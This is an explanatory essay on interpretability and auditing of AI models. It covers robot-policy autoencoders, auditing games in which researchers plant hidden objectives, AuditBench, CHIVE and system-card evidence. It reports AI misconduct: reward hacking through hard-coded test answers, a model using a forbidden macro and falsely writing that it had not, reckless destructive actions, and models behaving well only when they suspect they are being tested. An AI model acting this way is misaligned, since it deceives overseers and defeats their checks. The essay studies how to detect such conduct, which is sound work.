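Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. One of them, π0.5, has about 3 billion weights, more than 2,000 times as many as the Sokoban network. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why tools built for language models transfer poorly to these models. A researcher can often name a feature of a language model by looking at the words it promotes, but these models output movements instead of words. Testing an edit also requires running the robot through a whole task, because a small change in one movement may have no effect or may cause a failure much later.

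The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the policy network's internal activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method then ranks the features by how their activity changes around events such as a grasp or a release.

The robot could fail even when the autoencoder reconstructed the activity well. A model called OpenVLA normally completed 68% of its simulated tasks. At one of its middle layers, the autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variance, but when the researchers replaced the original activity with this reconstruction, the robot completed none of the tasks. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a tiny error can select the wrong step, and the errors then build up. π0.5 stayed above 95% in the same test. A provider could therefore truthfully report that its features account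 for 99.9% of the variance even if they miss something the robot needs.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) asked whether such robots follow their instructions at all. They tested five vision-language-action models and one policy without language. In the simplest test, they left the instruction blank. On one group of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96.0% of the time without an instruction and 99.2% with one. On another group, it succeeded 12.0% of the time without an instruction and 98.8% with one. They conclude that most of the models rely on the instruction mainly when the scene doesn't already reveal the task.

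Probes could still read the instruction from the internal activity of all five models. An auditor who relied only on the probes might report that the robot acts on its instructions, even though on some tasks it would have done much the same without them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, also from 2026, traces the effects of altered instructions inside the components that produce movements in two robot models.

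Grant and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the robot faced another. With π0.5, the robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed a different scene. In 50 trials on a real robot arm, they moved the original object by 10–15 centimetres, and the gripper went to the old position every time. They take this as evidence that the model stores movements tied to fixed positions, which would explain why small changes in a scene make these robots fail.

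The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the 99.6% suggests. At every step, the simulations overwrote the activity at two late layers of the component that produces π0.5's movements. Overwriting layers so close to the output may simply replay the recorded movements, whatever the model would otherwise have done with the new scene. Moving an object without altering the network's activity is a fairer test of whether the robot adapts. The paper cites a benchmark that did this, in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time and two other models always failed. An auditor could report that weakness without examining the network's internal activity.

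### From a laboratory result to a finding

The methods differ in the statements they can support and in how much work they take:

| Method | Statement it can support | Work in the published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the game or scene | The policy's actions depend on this object | An editable simulator, with 50 runs for each change to the Amidar score |
| Asking people to identify the goal | People can, or can't, recognise a bad goal from this explanation | Four specially trained agents and 100 participants |
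| Probe | The internal activity contains this information | 3,000 Sokoban games to train the probes and 1,000 to test them |
| Causal intervention | Changing this activity changes the actions in this way | 200 Sokoban levels for each of two kinds of edit |
| Working out the procedure from the weights | The network plans in this way, apart from listed gaps | Manual inspection of 96 channels |
| Interventions on robot models | This model relies on the scene more than on the instruction in these tasks | More than 420,000 runs, or about 70,000 for each of six policies |

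These studies took place in games, simulators and laboratories, and none was part of a certification or an accident investigation. A certifier would need conclusions that hold across a whole range of operating conditions, and even the Sokoban account has gaps. The first method in the table is the easiest for a second auditor to repeat, so it makes sense to start with it and examine the network's internals when the behaviour can't be explained from outside.

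An accident investigator has the narrower task of explaining a single run. If a self-driving car with a memory fails to brake for a pedestrian, the investigator could replay the sensor data with one thing changed, such as a shadow on the road, and see whether the car would have braked. The replay is reliable only if it starts with the memory the car had when the replayed data begins. The investigator can recompute that memory if the network is deterministic and the log holds every input since the car started. Otherwise, the car must have recorded it. If the change makes the car slow down earlier, its cameras would have recorded different images from then on, so the investigator needs a simulator that can reproduce the street and the pedestrian's response.

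## Auditing games on language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or tool call. The software picks each token using probabilities the model computes and adds it to the text, which becomes the next state. *PROBE* (2026) describes the audit of a tool-using agent as a game between two policies, the agent and an automated auditor. The auditor sees only the conversation, as a customer would, while the agent also sees its instructions and whatever its tools return. Even a complete set of replies may therefore not show what the agent did to produce them.

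In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and score investigators on whether they find it. This is closer to an auditor's task than any other test of interpretability, because the investigators have to work out what is wrong with a model without a list of options to choose from. The organisers know the answer, so they can check the findings. These results are especially useful for language models because supervisors have little else to rely on. For example, the US guidance on model risk for banks does not cover generative AI.

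### The first blind game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first blind game with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, with a planted objective of exploiting errors in reward models. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to train language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the objective was planted. The training data included invented documents about an academic paper that listed 52 reward model errors, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate and scoring answers lower for sending users to a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them.

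Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed to find the objective.

This result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it appears, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents. It is therefore unclear how much the weights contributed. There were also only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the weights.

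### Three tools for reading internal activity

The successful teams' methods included a sparse autoencoder, a tool researchers also used to break robot models' internal activity into features. A person or another model then has to name each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and noting what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change.

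An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's internal activity and answers questions about it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive. They tested it on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internal activity. On one of their three secret-keeping tasks, however, a method that used only the models' outputs did better.

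Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. Two auditors who ask the same thing in different words may therefore get different answers. An oracle can also build a false answer from details in the question.

A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. One language model turns the internal activity, h, into a few paragraphs of English, and a second turns the English back into numbers, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

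FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Here h̄ is the average activity, so a pair that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect pair would score 1. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The training rewards descriptions that help the second model rebuild the activity, whether or not they are true. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the text didn't mention. Such false statements were common and did not become rarer during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text.

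Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the first blind game with AI investigators built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave them different tools. To succeed, an investigator had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Investigators with a natural-language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without any training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, because it revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not what connected them.

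Investigators sometimes did worse with more access. Those who could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than those who could search all the training data. The group with full access assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

The autoencoder succeeded at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model errors. This is a major limitation, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the researchers trained autoencoders at a later layer, the descriptions never mentioned reward models, though they often mentioned particular habits. The verbalizing model also started as a copy of the suspect model, so its descriptions may draw on what the suspect model's weights contain as well as on the activity it was given. That isn't a problem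 when the aim is to expose a hidden objective, but it makes a description weaker evidence about a particular decision.

### AuditBench

A human team can play a given game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator on a much larger set of targets in *AuditBench* (2026). They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others are narrow, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

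Each behaviour appears in four models, for a total of 56 models. Two of the four learned it from documents that describe the behaviour, and two from conversations that demonstrate it. Within each pair, one model admits to the behaviour less often than the other when asked.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and write the target's instructions in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one more tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target.

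| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
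| Shifting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only a model's outputs. The five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped only on the less guarded models that had learned from documents, where the investigator's average success was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On the less guarded models that had learned from demonstrations, the averages with and without these tools were within a point. On the more guarded models, the internal tools lowered the investigator's average success by 3.5 points when the models had learned from documents and by 3.8 points when they had learned from demonstrations.

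The 58.0% also depends heavily on how the models were trained. Having the model continue raw text revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because a model tends to reproduce its training documents in this mode. On the more guarded models trained on demonstrations, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A flaw that arises by accident has no documents describing it, so a regulator shouldn't expect 58% in practice.

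These results do not mean that outputs are always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game, Taylor and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperform on purpose.

The scoring is also generous by an auditor's standards. An investigator can be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed, whereas a bank validator who filed ten suspicions, one of them correct, would not have a defensible finding. Because every target has a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report a problem in a sound model.

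### From evidence to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools were good at producing clues but didn't help the investigator find the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three failings.

The investigator often made little use of the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the target continue raw text, it never did. When it could force the first words of a reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. Adding a helper model that wrote varied prompts removed most of this problem, which explains the increase from about 35% to more than 50%.

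Some tools made the investigator worse at finding planted behaviours. When it had Petri's transcripts to read, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did otherwise, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. It then missed behaviours it would have found with chat alone. For example, it found that a model withheld information from users who might harm animals in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 37 of 64 with Petri. Shifting a model's activity towards honesty hurt the investigator's performance even more, because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

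In other runs, the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder identified features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The tools helped substantially in a few cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On the less guarded version trained on documents, chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8, an activation oracle in 14, and two of the output-only tools in 15.

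A vendor therefore proves rather little by showing that its tool's output contains the answer. In the experiments with people, participants who saw accurate explanations also often failed to work out what the model was doing.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026, the study *Would this change your answer?* tested the same kinds of tool on behaviour that had arisen naturally. Its method, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out surprising behaviour, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

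In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. The two inputs are called "max" and "min", but with inputs of 10 and 2 the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator changed only the input names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error.

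Each experiment becomes a counterfactual claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and they dropped the claims in between. Renaming the inputs changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit was labelled true. The wide margin is sensible because two batches of 30 responses can easily differ by 10 points by chance.

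A second AI then read the original conversation and the proposed edit and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of the three internal tools up to five times. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the second AI rated a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

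| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help on a second target model either. The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but this made no difference.

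To find out why, they searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims, looking for any explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. They found one for three claims (0.6%). The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but not whether they were connected, so the predictor had to guess. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already learn from the conversation.

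The descriptions changed the predictor's answers, mostly towards predicting that an edit wouldn't matter. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, while its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%. In an earlier run, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and supplied the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a different tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions referred repeatedly to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had just picked a celebrity. Without the descriptions, the predictor had identified the default setting and answered correctly.

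The method may be the more useful result for an auditor who can query the model. A full investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating AI, excluding the cost of running the target, and produced evidence that a second auditor can check by repeating the edits.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the autoencoder in several ways, such as letting it read many layers at once and penalising false statements. Most of their test scores rose, but one that resembles CHIVE did not. In that test, the target model, Qwen3-8B, answered a multiple-choice question that had a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and a judge had to tell from the autoencoder's description whether the mark had caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's internal activity may contain little information about what the model would have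 done otherwise. If so, translating that activity more accurately will not reveal what caused an answer.

The same paper has a more encouraging result, with a catch. Qwen3-8B was better at judging when a book was written, or a writer's native language, from descriptions of its own internal activity than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate still, and it needed only the text. An auditor may sometimes do better to hire a stronger reader than to open up the model. (A survey from the same month, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats the problem of making internal tools useful to AI investigators as unsolved.)

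### How far these results carry over to real audits

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in 61 small models, including a preference for Italian food and a tendency to bring up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An activation oracle's success still varied widely with the method. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked up the habit from another model's outputs. It succeeded 10.8% of the time when the researchers worked the habit into the data for an ordinary stage of training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise.

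Their best results also generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the habit. The auditor of a commercial model may not have such a version, and none exists if the flaw was there from the start.

*Would this change your answer?* offers a plausible reason for the difference. A planted behaviour often appears in the internal activity as a topic unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word, so an investigator can look for whatever is out of place. That strategy fails when a natural behaviour comes from something in the prompt. This objection weakens the case for internal tools more than the case for the games, since the tools had only modest success even on targets that favoured them.

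CHIVE has the opposite bias because it keeps only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can switch on or off. It would probably exclude a hidden objective that shapes all of a model's answers. AuditBench tests whether a tool helps find what is wrong with a model, while CHIVE tests whether it helps explain why the model did one particular thing. An auditor may need to do both, and a tool that fails at one could still be good at the other.

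The effect of using AI investigators is harder to judge. Haiku 4.5 was a small model when AuditBench appeared and is now well behind the best. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and investigators to narrow as investigators improve. A human expert might also have recognised what the competitive-programming features meant. But weak investigators can't explain the CHIVE result, since three much stronger models gained nothing either. A trial in which working auditors use these tools on AuditBench's models would be more informative than another test with a better AI.

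The remaining objection is that predicting the effect of an edit is only a proxy, because anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens. The researchers accept this. They allowed predictors only to read, since a predictor that could change the prompt would just be running the experiment. They argue that developers use internal tools mainly for questions nobody can check, such as whether a model secretly suspected it was being tested, and that a tool that fails on questions with known answers deserves less trust on these. That seems right, though such failures don't prove that the tools also fail on the questions nobody can check.

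The researchers also tested how useful these tools are for suggesting hypotheses that an auditor then checks by other means, which defenders often say is their purpose. They took four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to a cause, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, an auditor should ask a language model for guesses before paying for a tool that generates hypotheses.

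### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers already use these tools before releasing models and report some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Most of the public examples come from Anthropic, whose staff or research fellows also wrote most of the studies above, including the unfavourable ones.

The most convincing example led to a flaw in the training data that people could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a foreign speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

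Other findings concern what a model "knew". In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros. It used one and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its internal activity referred to misleading a grader, but its output never mentioned this. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions on a user's behalf, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

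An outsider can check that the model used a macro, but the claim about awareness is much harder to verify. The CHIVE result is a reason for caution, because a description that mentions a grader doesn't establish that thoughts about a grader caused the behavior.

Anthropic has given other reasons for its more cautious decisions. It attributed its decision in April 2026 not to make Mythos Preview generally available to the model's large increase in capabilities. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

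Internal evidence matters more to the argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because its alignment assessment would probably have found it. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass the assessment and still be dangerous.

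Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. They used a natural-language autoencoder to describe the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each response, and counted the response if any description referred to being tested. The share of responses counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, none of the model's responses stated any suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the share was 4%. It generally fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they altered the model's activity to strengthen the idea of a test, and fell when they weakened that idea.

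This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages mean little because checking 100 points instead of 50 would raise them. On a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the autoencoder detected suspicion less often than the model's output expressed it explicitly.

By November 2026, a similar measure had become a headline figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge assigns the score. A score of 6 requires that the internal readings "connect the state to a concrete choice or action". The CHIVE researchers almost never found causal claims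 like this in the output of a natural-language autoencoder, so the judge may often be inferring the connection. The rise between models is probably more trustworthy than the 43% figure, if Anthropic used the same tools and judge each time.

cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little idea of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's release on 9 November, with the Fable version open to all users. A regulator could ask for the missing experiment, which is to repeat the safety tests while suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion and count how many more times it misbehaves. The count would come from observable actions, so a second examiner could check it. The suppression might disturb other parts of the model, so the test would need a control in which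 the developer makes an unrelated change of the same size. It also requires the weights, which means that an outside auditor can run it only with the developer's cooperation.
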